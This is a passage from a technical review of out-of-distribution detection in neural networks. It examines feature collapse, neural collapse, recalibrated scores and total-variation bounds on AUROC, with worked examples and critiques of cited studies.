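| Colon, Tissue, EuroSAT (satellite images), Fashion, Food | 0.86 to 1.15 | at most 7% |
| Yoga poses | 1.13 | 65.1% |
| Garbage | about 13 | 77.2% |
| Rock | about 62 | 89.5% |

Ten evenly spaced classes with no variance within each class would give a ratio of 0.9, so the first five datasets are close to complete collapse. On Colon, for example, the effective rank was 5.2 out of a possible 2,048. Rock and Garbage did not collapse. Their images vary widely within each class, so this fits the explanation.

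Yang and colleagues count Yoga as a sixth collapsed dataset, but of its two measurements, only the low ratio supports this. The ratio is low because the variance is concentrated in a few directions, about 4.5 for four classes. Nearly two-thirds of the variance lies within classes, almost as large a share as for Garbage.

Training on varied data can also produce features with a rank near the number of classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found an effective rank about as low as the number of classes for ten ImageNet classes, unless they added a term to the training loss that keeps features apart. ImageNet is the standard example of varied training data. Low rank by itself therefore cannot explain why single-domain detectors fail.

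The explanation also requires that OOD inputs land in the class subspace, close to ID inputs. Yang and colleagues tested part of this by measuring how much of each feature vector lies outside the subspace. For the six datasets they class as collapsed, OOD inputs had a larger average component outside it than ID inputs in 28 of 30 data splits. The same was true in all ten splits of Rock and Garbage. So even in collapsed networks, the average OOD input differed from the average ID input in directions the classes do not use. A difference in averages can be tiny compared with the spread around them, so this result does not show how well anyone could separate individual inputs.

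### A proof that the domain information disappears

*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, gives a mathematical argument for the same loss. It describes an input *x* as two independent parts, domain features *x<sub>d</sub>* (such as the look of an X-ray) and class features *x<sub>y</sub>* (such as signs of a disease). The network turns *x* into a representation *z*, from which it predicts the label *y*.

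The argument uses mutual information, *I(a; b)*, which measures how much knowing *a* tells one about *b* and is zero when the two are independent. It assumes that training finds the representation with the lowest value of

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

The first term penalises a representation for the information it keeps about the input, and the second rewards it for information about the label. The constant β sets the balance between them.

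One can see the result from the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(x_d, x_y; z) = I(x_y; z) + I(x_d; z \mid x_y)$$

In a single-domain training set, the label depends only on *x<sub>y</sub>*. Suppose a representation *z* keeps some information about the domain features *x<sub>d</sub>*. If we replace *x<sub>d</sub>* with a random draw before computing *z*, the last term vanishes, and *z* keeps exactly as much information about the label. This lowers the loss, so any representation that minimizes the loss must have *I(x<sub>d</sub>; z)* = 0.

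The theorem holds for an idealised learner. Real domain and class features are seldom independent. For example, if scabbed leaves mostly come from one orchard and healthy leaves from another, the lighting helps to predict the disease. Real networks also minimise a classification loss, and nothing guarantees that they compress their inputs fully, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

A further gap, which matters more for detection, is that the theorem allows features that separate unknown inputs from known ones. This is because mutual information depends on which inputs one averages over, and the training loss involves only the training domain. Suppose the training images are all grey X-rays, and one feature equals an image's colour saturation. That feature is zero on every training image, so it carries no information about them and adds nothing to the loss, yet it would perfectly separate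 X-rays from colour photographs. Weight decay tends to shrink unused weights, but the proof does not assume it.

The measured failures are also only partial. If ID and OOD inputs had identical feature distributions, a threshold that accepted 95% of ID inputs would also accept 95% of OOD inputs. A network trained on medical images had an FPR@95 of 53% on handwritten digits, which is very poor for such an obvious difference but far below 95%. A fine-tuned ResNet-50 was still better at detecting images from other domains than unseen classes from its own domain, with an average FPR@95 over the benchmark of 38.9% and 61.8% respectively.

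To cover partial loss, the paper turns to Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest possible error rate. With two equally common domains and an error rate *e*, it gives

$$I(d; z) \ge 1 - h(e), \qquad h(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

where *d* says which domain the input comes from. A detector that is wrong 10% of the time proves that the features hold at least 0.53 bits about the domain, out of a possible 1. Yang and colleagues also read the inequality in the other direction, taking poor detection as a sign that little information remains. That does not follow. A poor result may only mean that the detector fails to use what the features contain.

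### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Pretraining on varied data gives a network features that separate many domains, and fine-tuning on a narrow task can reduce that separation. Uppaal, Hu and Li showed this in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) with RoBERTa, an older language model. They computed distances between text features both before and after ten epochs of fine-tuning on the ID dataset. The table gives FPR@95 with the Mahalanobis distance.

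| ID texts | OOD texts | Pretrained only | Fine-tuned with the usual classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs for testing inference (RTE) | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | Short film reviews (SST-2) | 0.4% | 61.8% |
| Some categories of news | Other categories of news | 93.9% | 46.7% |

In the first three rows, the OOD texts come from a different source, and the pretrained features separated them almost perfectly. In the last row, the OOD texts come from unseen classes in the same source. The pretrained features were nearly useless there, and fine-tuning halved the error. The paper prints the same figures in that row for a second fine-tuning loss, probably through a copying mistake, but a third loss gave a similar 50.2%.

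Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the features cluster. Before fine-tuning, texts from each source form one large cluster, well away from the others. Fine-tuning splits the ID cluster into one cluster per class, and OOD texts end up in the gaps between them. As training went on, OOD detection got worse even though accuracy on the ID classes improved.

More recent image networks show a similar trend. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels on a wide range of images, on single-domain data. Its effective rank fell during training, while FPR@95 tended to rise. Tracking one network through training is better evidence than comparing different networks, because the starting weights and architecture stay the same. Without fine-tuning, DINOv2 had an FPR@95 of 1.09% on images from other domains and 81.21% on unseen classes from the same domain, much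 like RoBERTa.

The size and even the direction of the effect can depend on the detector. Ming and Li (2024), as cited by ElAraby and colleagues, found that the effect of fine-tuning models trained on both images and text varied strongly with the score and the fine-tuning method. In all of these studies, a claim that a model is worse at OOD detection also needs to specify the kind of OOD input.

### Losses that pull each class together

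Some training methods compact the classes on purpose. CenterLoss adds a penalty for the distance between an input's features and a learned centre for its class:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert h_i - c_{y_i}\rVert^2$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* is the feature vector of training image *i*, *c<sub>y<sub>i</sub></sub>* is the centre of its class, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. One might expect tighter clusters to leave more empty space in which OOD inputs stand out.

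Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found a small effect in the other direction. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without CenterLoss and tested it on house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. CenterLoss improved classification accuracy but lowered average AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%. Ray attributes the drop to very tight clusters narrowing the gaps between classes and distorting the covariance matrix used to compute the Mahalanobis distance.

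The experiment changes how compact the classes are, so it is more direct evidence than a comparison between datasets. But the AUROC measures a whole detection system. The system joins features from an early and a late layer, scales them to length one, and passes the Mahalanobis distance and two other quantities to a small additional network. That network is trained on 5,000 house-number images, and one of the three tests uses different images from the same collection. A fall of 1.17 points could come from the features or from how the additional network combines its inputs.

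Ray notes that scaling features to length one encourages compact classes early in training. Both versions of his system use scaled features, so both may have had fairly compact classes. The result is therefore better evidence against adding more compactness than against compactness itself.

### The dispute over neural collapse

Classes can also become compact without any special loss. A network trained long after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images tends towards neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and spread out as evenly as possible. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with these means, and the network comes to choose the class with the nearest mean.

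The centred class means spread out as evenly as possible, so the cosine of the angle between any two approaches −1/(*C* − 1), where *C* is the number of classes. In the limit, the angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. This limiting arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

Yang and colleagues treat neural collapse as the extreme form of domain-sensitivity collapse and call it "catastrophic for OOD detection". A fully collapsed network with ten classes maps its training data to ten points, with no variance in the remaining directions. If those directions are the ones that would reveal a foreign domain, the features no longer separate that domain from the training data. Their evidence is the group of low-rank, single-domain networks that detect OOD inputs poorly, and Ray's CenterLoss experiment is consistent with their view.

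Other researchers find that collapse helps separate known from unknown inputs. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between each class mean and the mean of the OOD features at intervals during training. The angles approached 90° for both OOD datasets, house numbers and CIFAR-100 images, so on average the OOD inputs moved out of the directions of the known classes.

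Their detector uses this directly. Let *P* project a feature vector onto the main directions of the ID data. The score is the share of the vector's length that survives the projection:

$$S_{\text{NECO}}(x) = \frac{\lVert Ph\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

A vector that lies entirely in the ID directions scores 1, and one at right angles to them scores 0. For transformers, the method also multiplies this score by the maximum logit. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the combined score had an average AUROC of 94.05% and an FPR@95 of 27.51%, compared with 92.99% and 33.13% for the maximum logit alone.

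The supporting theorem concerns only the mean of the OOD features, as Ben Ammar and colleagues point out. That mean can be orthogonal to the ID features even when the score can't detect the individual OOD inputs. Suppose the ID data use the first two of three directions, and two OOD inputs have features (5, 0, 1) and (−5, 0, 1). Their mean is (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to the ID directions and scores 0. But each input scores 5/√26 ≈ 0.98, almost the same as an ID input.

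In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) computed each image's Mahalanobis distance to every class mean and sorted the distances. On ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ID images were typically close to one class and far from all the others, while OOD images were fairly far from every class.

Their detector adds the variance of these distances to the usual score. With four classes, an ID image might have squared distances of 1, 20, 20 and 20, which have a variance of 67.7. For an OOD image with squared distances of 12, 20, 20 and 20, the variance is 12. In the CIFAR experiments, the average variance for ID images was higher than the median for every OOD set.

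Kim and Yoon connect the pattern to neural collapse by proving bounds on the variance for ID inputs. They assume that class means are evenly spaced and that each ID input is closer to its own class mean than half the distance between means. This assumption fails in the common case of the transformer ViT-B on ImageNet, because a thousand evenly spaced class means need at least 999 dimensions and ViT-B has only 768 features. The difference in variance between ID and OOD images was weaker for ViT-B.

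Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Across four OOD datasets, layers that had collapsed more strongly detected OOD inputs better, with a correlation of 0.77. Their features were also harder to reuse for new classes, with a correlation of −0.60 between collapse and reusability. Later layers usually collapse more, but they also contain more refined information about the classes, so we cannot tell from the first correlation how much of the better detection comes from collapse.

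Both sides cite a 2023 study by Haas and colleagues on scaling features to length one, but they disagree about what it found. Ben Ammar, Harun, Ray and their co-authors describe it as showing that collapse is associated with better detection. Yang and colleagues describe it as showing that collapse harms separation and that the scaling partly offsets this harm.

### Where OOD inputs land after the classes collapse

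Both results are possible because collapse describes only what happens to ID inputs. A small example shows why an OOD input's position in feature space matters. Three collapsed classes have means at (4, 0, 0), (−2, 3.46, 0) and (−2, −3.46, 0), and each class's weight vector has length one and points towards its mean. An ID input then lies almost exactly on a class mean and has an energy score of 4.00. The table places an OOD input in four positions.

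| Where the OOD input lands | Features | Distance to nearest class mean | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a class mean | (4, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.00 |
| Beside a class mean, outside the class plane | (4, 0, 2) | 2 | 4.00 |
| Halfway between two class means | (1, 1.73, 0) | 3.46 | 1.72 |
| At the centre | (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1.10 |

An OOD input on a class mean has the same features as an ID input, so the separation is lost. In the other three positions, collapse helps distance-based detectors because even a short distance from the nearest class mean is unusual once the classes have shrunk to points. If ID inputs scattered widely around their class means, some would also be 2 or even 3.46 units away, and a detector would confuse them with OOD inputs. The energy score misses the input at (4, 0, 2) because the weights in the third direction are zero.

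The helpful studies mostly report that OOD inputs lie away from the class means. Ben Ammar and colleagues plotted the features of a transformer trained on CIFAR-10 along the two main ID directions and found that textures, house numbers and a set of unusual ImageNet pictures gathered around the origin. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* reports that ID features, once centred, cluster along the weight vectors and spread outwards into the even arrangement described above.

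The theory of the harmful case requires the opposite, that OOD inputs project close to ID inputs in the class subspace and have almost no component outside it. Single-domain training could cause this if the network responds only to the few patterns that distinguish its classes. A car whose reflections resemble rust spots would then have features close to those of the rusted leaves. A network trained on aeroplanes, birds and trucks responds to many more patterns, so an unfamiliar picture is less likely to match one class on all of them.

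Separation also depends on the kind of OOD input. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, the *NECO* score reached an AUROC of 88.57% on house numbers, compared with 76.40% for the energy score. On CIFAR-10 images, which show objects much like those in CIFAR-100, *NECO* reached only 70.26%, compared with 75.25% for the energy score. The same network can therefore map house numbers to features outside the main ID directions while the features of unfamiliar animals and vehicles stay largely inside them.

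A direct test would follow the same networks from early training to full collapse, some trained on one domain and others on many. At each stage it would compare the distance from OOD inputs to the nearest ID inputs with the distances among held-out ID inputs, separately for new classes and foreign domains. Collapse improves separation if ID distances shrink faster than OOD distances, and destroys it if OOD inputs move onto the class means as quickly as ID inputs do. The existing studies each measure part of this: *NECO* measures average angles, *MahaVar* measures distances to every class, and Yang and colleagues measure the average component outside the class subspace.

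## The argument that no adjustment of the score brings lost separation back

ElAraby and colleagues argue that recentring the scores cannot restore the margin lost when new classes crowd a network's feature space. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that if ID and OOD inputs have indistinguishable features, no detector that uses those features can work well. The same applies to detectors that use the logits, because the network computes the logits from the features.

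Both claims rest on the same argument:

1. A recalibrated score depends only on an input's features.
2. No function of the features can separate ID from OOD inputs better than the two feature distributions differ.
3. The two distributions used to be apart and now overlap.
4. So no recalibration can restore the earlier separation.

TOOD, which recentres energies task by task, satisfies the first premise because it uses only the logits and constants fixed in advance. Two inputs with the same features *h* therefore get the same corrected score.

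### Inputs with identical features

If two inputs, a leaf and a flower, have exactly the same features, they also have the same logits, the same predicted class and the same distance to every class mean. Adjusting the scores by class or by task shifts both equally, so the detector still accepts both or rejects both.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses the term feature collapse for when a network maps OOD inputs to the same features as ID inputs. It also gives a simple check. If the densities that a detector assigns to ID and OOD features do not overlap, no OOD input can have the same features as an ID input. Overlapping densities do not prove feature collapse, because inputs with different features can have equal densities.

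Yang and colleagues use a small linear model to show how training could give different inputs identical features. Each input is *x* = *ya* + *s*, where the label *y* is +1 or −1, *a* is the direction that separates the two classes, and *s* is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes *h* = *Ax* and classifies from *h*, and weight decay penalises large entries in *A*. Responding to any other direction would add to the penalty without helping to predict the label, so the best *A* responds only to *a*.

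If *a* points along the first axis, the inputs (1, 0.2) and (1, 50) have the same features, even though the second is far outside the training data.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) constructed pairs of very different images that have the same logits. They used an invertible network, which turns an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. Some of those numbers are the logits, and the rest, which the researchers call nuisance variables, don't affect the predicted class.

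They made each pair by combining the logits of one image with the nuisance variables of another and running the network backwards. On ImageNet, the resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the same 1,000 logits as the first. The invertible network was a reasonable classifier for its time. Its top prediction was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18. ResNet-152 is not invertible, so they instead adjusted an image by gradient descent until its logits approximately matched those of another image.

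The maximum softmax probability, the energy score and every recalibration of them give two images the same score if their logits are identical. But Jacobsen and colleagues built these images to share logits, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary photographs do.

The two images in each pair also share only their logits, and the invertible network's nuisance variables still distinguish them. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this on a synthetic task with two spheres, one inside the other. They found paths from the inner sphere to the outer one along which the original classifier's prediction never changed. A second classifier, which they trained on the nuisance variables, did not have this fault.

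### How overlap limits every score

ID and OOD features seldom coincide exactly, so the second premise needs a measure of partial overlap. The total variation distance *d* is the largest difference between the shares of ID and OOD inputs whose features fall in any one set *A*:

$$d = \max_A \big[P_{\text{ID}}(A) - P_{\text{OOD}}(A)\big]$$

It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

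The proof takes one step. Any score computed from the features, together with a threshold, picks out a set of feature vectors that the detector accepts. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID inputs in that set, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD inputs in it. By the definition of *d*, their difference cannot exceed *d*:

$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + d$$

With *d* = 0.2, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept at least 75% of OOD inputs. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on recognising machine-written text, gives the same limit for detectors that decide partly at random, so randomness does not help. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) states the limit in terms of the two error rates, whose sum is at least 1 − *d*.

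AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR. Writing *f* for the FPR and remembering that the TPR cannot exceed 1,

$$\text{AUROC} \le \int_0^1 \min(f+d,\,1)\,df = \frac{1}{2} + d - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

For *d* = 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies this bound to AI-written and human-written text. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats the bound as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but that detector's AUROC is often lower, as in this invented example.

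| Where the features fall | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Close to a class mean | 50% | 30% |
| Between class means | 30% | 30% |
| Far from every class | 20% | 40% |

Here *d* is again 0.2, the difference in the top row. Suppose a detector's score depends only on which of the three regions an input falls in. The best such score ranks the regions by their ratio of ID to OOD inputs, which is the order in the table. An ID input close to a class mean then ranks above 85% of OOD inputs, counting ties as half. One between class means ranks above 55%, and one far from every class ranks above 20%. Averaging these percentages, weighted by the ID shares, gives an AUROC of 63%.

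Reaching 68% would require 20% of ID inputs to lie where there are no OOD inputs, 20% of OOD inputs to lie where there are no ID inputs, and the remaining 80% of each group to have identical distributions.

For some distributions one can calculate the best AUROC exactly. If the features of each group form a bell curve with the same standard deviation, and the gap between the two means is *g* standard deviations, the difference between a random ID value and a random OOD value has mean *g* and variance 2. The chance that the ID value is higher is therefore

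$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With many features and a shared covariance matrix, the same formula holds if *g* is the Mahalanobis distance between the two means.

| Gap in standard deviations | *d* | Limit from *d* | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 67.8% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 81.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 95.0% | 92.1% |
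| 3 | 0.87 | 99.1% | 98.3% |

If training halves the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs from 2 standard deviations to 1, the best possible AUROC falls from 92% to 76%, and shifting or stretching the score cannot raise it.

This argument applies to inputs judged one at a time. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that the total variation distance grows when a detector judges many independent samples from the same source together. If a camera sends 25 photographs that are either all ID or all OOD, averaging their scores cuts the random variation to a fifth. A gap of 0.5 standard deviations becomes 2.5, and AUROC rises from 64% to 96%. Successive photographs from one camera resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller.

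### Recentring in a synthetic stream

ElAraby and colleagues tested recentring on their synthetic clusters, in which the ID classes lie on a sphere around the OOD inputs. A small network learned the 16 classes over eight tasks.

In one version of the experiment, the clusters stayed well apart and only the output layer grew. The newest task's average energy rose about 18 units above the first task's, and TOOD recovered up to 5.1 points of average AUROC over the first five tasks. In the other version, the output layer stayed the same size but the clusters overlapped. The AUROC was about 50%, and TOOD recovered essentially nothing.

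TOOD's corrected score is a function of the features, so any AUROC it achieves, including the 5.1 points, was available from them before the correction. Any recalibration that works likewise recovers only separation that the features still had.

The failure in the other version is harder to interpret. If the ID clusters spread over the centre of the sphere, the ID and OOD inputs became alike, and even a detector that read the raw inputs could not have told them apart. That loss is more severe than crowding in a CIFAR-10 network, where the raw images of house numbers and cats still look different. If the ID clusters instead mostly overlapped one another, the OOD cluster may have stayed distinct, and an AUROC of 50% could reflect the classifier's confusion between classes.

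The best possible AUROC can be calculated when the shapes of the clusters are known, and it would settle the question, but ElAraby and colleagues do not report it. They also ran the experiment with only one random seed.

### Recentring distances

ElAraby and colleagues also tried the same kind of correction on distances in trained networks. They measured how far each image's features were from the nearest class prototype, a point that represents the class, and normalised these distances separately for each task. This lowered average AUROC by 0.76 points. They conclude that adjusting the centres of the scores does not restore geometric separation.

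The result does not show that the separation had been lost. Recentring by task can help only if typical distances differ between tasks. Suppose ID images usually lie 1 unit from their nearest prototype in every task. The correction then shifts all distances by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged, whether OOD images usually lie 1.1 units away or 5. ElAraby and colleagues found little drift in the features of old tasks, so there may have been little for the correction to fix.

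The experiment shows that this normalisation does not fix distance scores in continual learning. Other functions of the same features, such as one that weights their directions differently, could still do better.

### Bounds for networks with collapsed features

Yang and colleagues take a more theoretical route. They derive limits on how much the scores of ID and OOD inputs can differ when a network has kept little more than its class subspace, the directions that separate its classes. The limits depend on three assumptions:

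- The part of a feature vector outside the class subspace is small for both ID and OOD inputs, with an average squared length of at most τ².
- Inside the subspace, the features of OOD inputs lie within a small distance ε of those of ID inputs.
- For logit-based scores, the final layer hardly responds to the part outside the subspace. It multiplies the length of that part by at most a small factor η.

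They measure the difference between two sets of scores with the Wasserstein distance *W*<sub>1</sub>, the average amount by which one would have to move the ID scores to turn their distribution into that of the OOD scores. With constants at their largest permitted values, the limits for nearest-neighbour distance and the energy score are

$$W_1^{\text{kNN}} \le \varepsilon + 4\tau^2, \qquad W_1^{\text{energy}} \le \lVert W\rVert\,\varepsilon + \eta\tau$$

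where ‖*W*‖ is the largest factor by which the final layer can stretch any feature vector. For the maximum softmax probability, the last term doubles. If ε = 0.05 and τ = 0.1, the nearest-neighbour scores of ID and OOD inputs can differ by at most 0.09 on average.

AUROC depends on how the difference between the two groups' mean scores compares with the spread, so a small difference can still give a high AUROC. If both groups of scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.09, a difference of 0.09 gives an AUROC of 76%. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same difference gives an AUROC of practically 100%. Collapse shrinks the spread of ID features, so the second case is a real possibility.

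The nearest-neighbour bound is also too strict as published. Suppose every ID input lies exactly on its class mean, and every OOD input has the same position inside the subspace but lies 0.1 units outside it. Then ε is 0 and τ is 0.1, so the bound is 0.04. But the nearest-neighbour distances are 0 for ID inputs and 0.1 for OOD inputs, so their difference exceeds the bound, and the detector has an AUROC of 100%. The error seems to come from applying a result about squared distances to ordinary distances, and replacing τ² with a multiple of τ would fix it.

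Yang and colleagues use a different argument for the Mahalanobis distance, which magnifies directions in which ID features vary little. In practice, people add a small constant *c* to every variance to keep the calculation stable, and this limits the magnification. The part outside the subspace can then contribute at most about τ²/*c*. But with τ² = 0.01 and *c* = 0.001, that limit is 10, which could be a large contribution.

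Their own measurements fit the bound on logit-based scores better than they fit the claim about distances. The table gives FPR@95 on images from other domains for ResNet-50 networks with ordinary training. The first four datasets are among those with the most collapsed features.

| Training data | Energy | Nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colon (tissue slides) | 70.7% | 13.3% | 12.7% |
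| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 50.1% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Fashion | 15.8% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| Food | 62.9% | 62.8% | 52.2% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 52.7% | 35.0% | 25.6% |

Colon had the lowest effective rank for its number of classes, yet the Mahalanobis distance gave an average FPR@95 of only 12.7%. Results varied considerably between the five data splits. The true and false positive rates differ by 95 − 12.7 = 82.3 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the ID and OOD features was at least 0.82 on average. The energy score did not capture most of this difference, though the features still contained it. On Food, all three detectors did badly, so the features there may have lost separation.

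These results also add importance to the finding that OOD inputs had a larger average component outside the class subspace than ID inputs in 38 of 40 data splits. That component can be small in absolute terms, as the bounds assume, and still be large compared with its size in ID inputs. Yang and colleagues say they "do not claim that no scoring rule could recover the signal".

### Scores that use more than the final features

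The first premise is true of any shift or stretch of a score computed from the final features, but some post-hoc detectors use other parts of the network. Catalyst uses activations from before the final pooling step, and ODIN alters the pixels and runs the network again. Two inputs with the same final features can still get different scores from either method.

The total variation distance can stay the same or shrink at each stage of a network, but it can never grow. Any set of feature vectors corresponds to the set of inputs that produce them, so if the features differ by some amount, the inputs must differ by at least as much. The same reasoning applies to each later stage:

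$$d_{\text{score}} \le d_{\text{logits}} \le d_{\text{features}} \le d_{\text{inputs}}$$

Information missing from the features may therefore still be available in an earlier layer or in the picture itself. Detectors that use more of the network can draw on it, but a recalibrated energy score cannot. The limit on recalibration is also stricter than the one in the argument, because the energy score depends only on the logits. The apple-leaf network reduces 512 features to five logits, so a great deal of information could be lost in that last step alone.

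### A smaller margin need not mean more overlap

The third premise, that the features now overlap, is an empirical claim. For continual learning, the main evidence is that the median distance from OOD images to their nearest ID image fell from 2.20 to 1.59. However, a uniform contraction of the feature space could produce the same fall without any new overlap.

Suppose the mean distance to the nearest ID neighbour is 1.20 units for held-out ID images and 2.20 for OOD images, and both groups' distances are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.50. The gap between the means is initially 1.00, or 2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 92%. The table shows two ways the mean OOD distance could fall to 1.59.

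| | Mean OOD distance | Mean ID distance | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2.20 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 92% |
| After, if all distances shrink | 1.59 | 0.87 | 0.36 | 92% |
| After, if only OOD distances shrink | 1.59 | 1.20 | 0.50 | 71% |

Distinguishing these cases would require the missing ID-to-ID distances. Even the drop to 71% would apply only to a detector that uses the distance to the nearest neighbour. Two inputs equally far from their nearest ID neighbours may lie in different directions, and another function of the features could use that difference to separate them.

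### Testing whether the features overlap

A detector's AUROC sets a minimum for *d* but no maximum. Rearranging the limit on AUROC gives

$$d \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\text{AUROC})}$$

An AUROC of 90% means that *d* is at least 0.55, while an AUROC of 55% means only that *d* is between 0.05 and 1.

Li and colleagues give an example in which the in-distribution and OOD features probably do overlap. They trained a ResNet-18 on only the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and used dogs as the OOD inputs. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning the features that distinguish cats from dogs. In a plot of the features, the dogs largely covered the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. That AUROC alone would be compatible with almost any amount of overlap.

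Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test on four networks trained on ImageNet, two ResNets and two vision transformers. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained a linear classifier on features labelled as ID or OOD and tested it on new examples. An ordinary detector never has such labels. On the harder OOD datasets, even this classifier could not separate the two groups cleanly, and they call its remaining error irreducible.

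That conclusion is too strong, because a linear classifier can fail to separate inputs that a curved boundary would separate. If ID inputs lie at −4 and 4 on a line and OOD inputs at 0, the best linear score has an AUROC of 50%, while the distance from zero separates them perfectly. OOD features sometimes gather at the centre of the ID classes, as in some networks with neural collapse. A test with more flexible classifiers and plenty of labelled data would be more convincing, although no finite test can rule out a function that separates the inputs better.

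A classifier trained with OOD labels can perform much better than ordinary detectors. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured how text and document models respond to switching off some of their attention heads, the parts that combine information across an input. In one test, the OOD texts were posts about Mac hardware, a topic left out of a language model's fine-tuning. The detectors that used only ID data all had AUROCs between 51% and 60%. A linear classifier trained on the models' responses with OOD labels reached 88.2%, so *d* was at least 0.51 for those responses.

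Across 19 such settings, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 87% to 100%, and none of the ordinary detectors matched it. These results show that several detectors can all do poorly while the measurements still contain most of the difference between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs. They don't directly measure how much the features overlap, because the responses include more than the final features.

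### When the conclusion holds

Even real overlap does not always show that recalibration cannot restore the lost separation, because the original detector may have been far from its limit. Suppose *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.7 as a network learns new classes, which lowers the limit on AUROC from 99.5% to 95.5%. If the energy score's AUROC fell from 80% to 65% over the same period, the overlap does not rule out a recalibration that brings it back to 80%. The bound would rule that out only if *d* were below about 0.37.

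None of these objections apply to a narrower version of the argument. If a detector judges inputs one at a time, and no function of the current features can reach the earlier AUROC on a particular kind of OOD input, then no recalibration of a score computed from those features can reach it either. This covers every shift, rescaling and correction by class or task, including ones that nobody has tried.

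The condition has to be checked for each kind of OOD input, because the network that confuses dogs with cats may still separate house numbers from both. For continual learning, one could train flexible classifiers on the features from the first and last checkpoints, using labelled ID and OOD images, and compare their AUROC on new images. If AUROC stayed high at the last checkpoint, crowding would have left most of the separation intact. If it fell well below the original detector's AUROC despite plenty of training data, recalibration would be very unlikely to help.

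ElAraby and colleagues did not run this test, but in their iCaRL experiment on CIFAR-10, TOOD recovered most of the 35 points of AUROC that the energy score had lost on the first task. Most of that loss therefore cannot have come from the features.

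## Separation that remains in the features but that the score does not read

A detector can also rank inputs badly when their features still differ, because its score doesn't depend on the difference. Recalibrating the score doesn't help in this case either, but a different function of the same features can help without retraining the network.

### A score at chance and a perfect score from the same features

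Suppose a network has two features and two classes, scab and rust. The scab logit is the first feature and the rust logit is its negative, so the second feature has no effect on the logits. The table shows four invented leaves and four flowers.

| Inputs | Features | Maximum logits | Squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves with scab | (3, 0.1), (5, −0.1) | 3, 5 | 2 each |
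| Leaves with rust | (−3, 0.1), (−5, −0.1) | 3, 5 | 2 each |
| Flowers | (3, 2), (5, 2), (−3, 2), (−5, 2) | 3, 5, 3, 5 | 401 each |

The maximum logit has an AUROC of 50%. Every flower has the same two logits as one of the leaves, so every other score computed from the logits also has an AUROC of 50%, and recalibrating these scores, by class or otherwise, does not change it.

The Mahalanobis distance separates the two groups perfectly. The class means are (4, 0) and (−4, 0), and within each class the leaves have a variance of 1 along the first feature and 0.01 along the second. A flower 2 units from the class means along the second feature is therefore 20 standard deviations away, which adds 400 to its squared distance.

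ViM's residual would also detect these flowers. The example is plausible, because OOD inputs mostly had a larger average component outside the class subspace in the networks that Yang and colleagues measured. But distance-based scores can miss a difference that remains in the features too.

### Feature lengths that mislead the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance works well on some networks and poorly on others that classify just as accurately. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two transformers on NINCO, a set of OOD images for ImageNet that people had checked for objects from ImageNet's classes. A SwinV2-B with 87.1% accuracy had an FPR@95 of 58.2%, while a ViT-B/16 with 84.5% accuracy had 31.3%.

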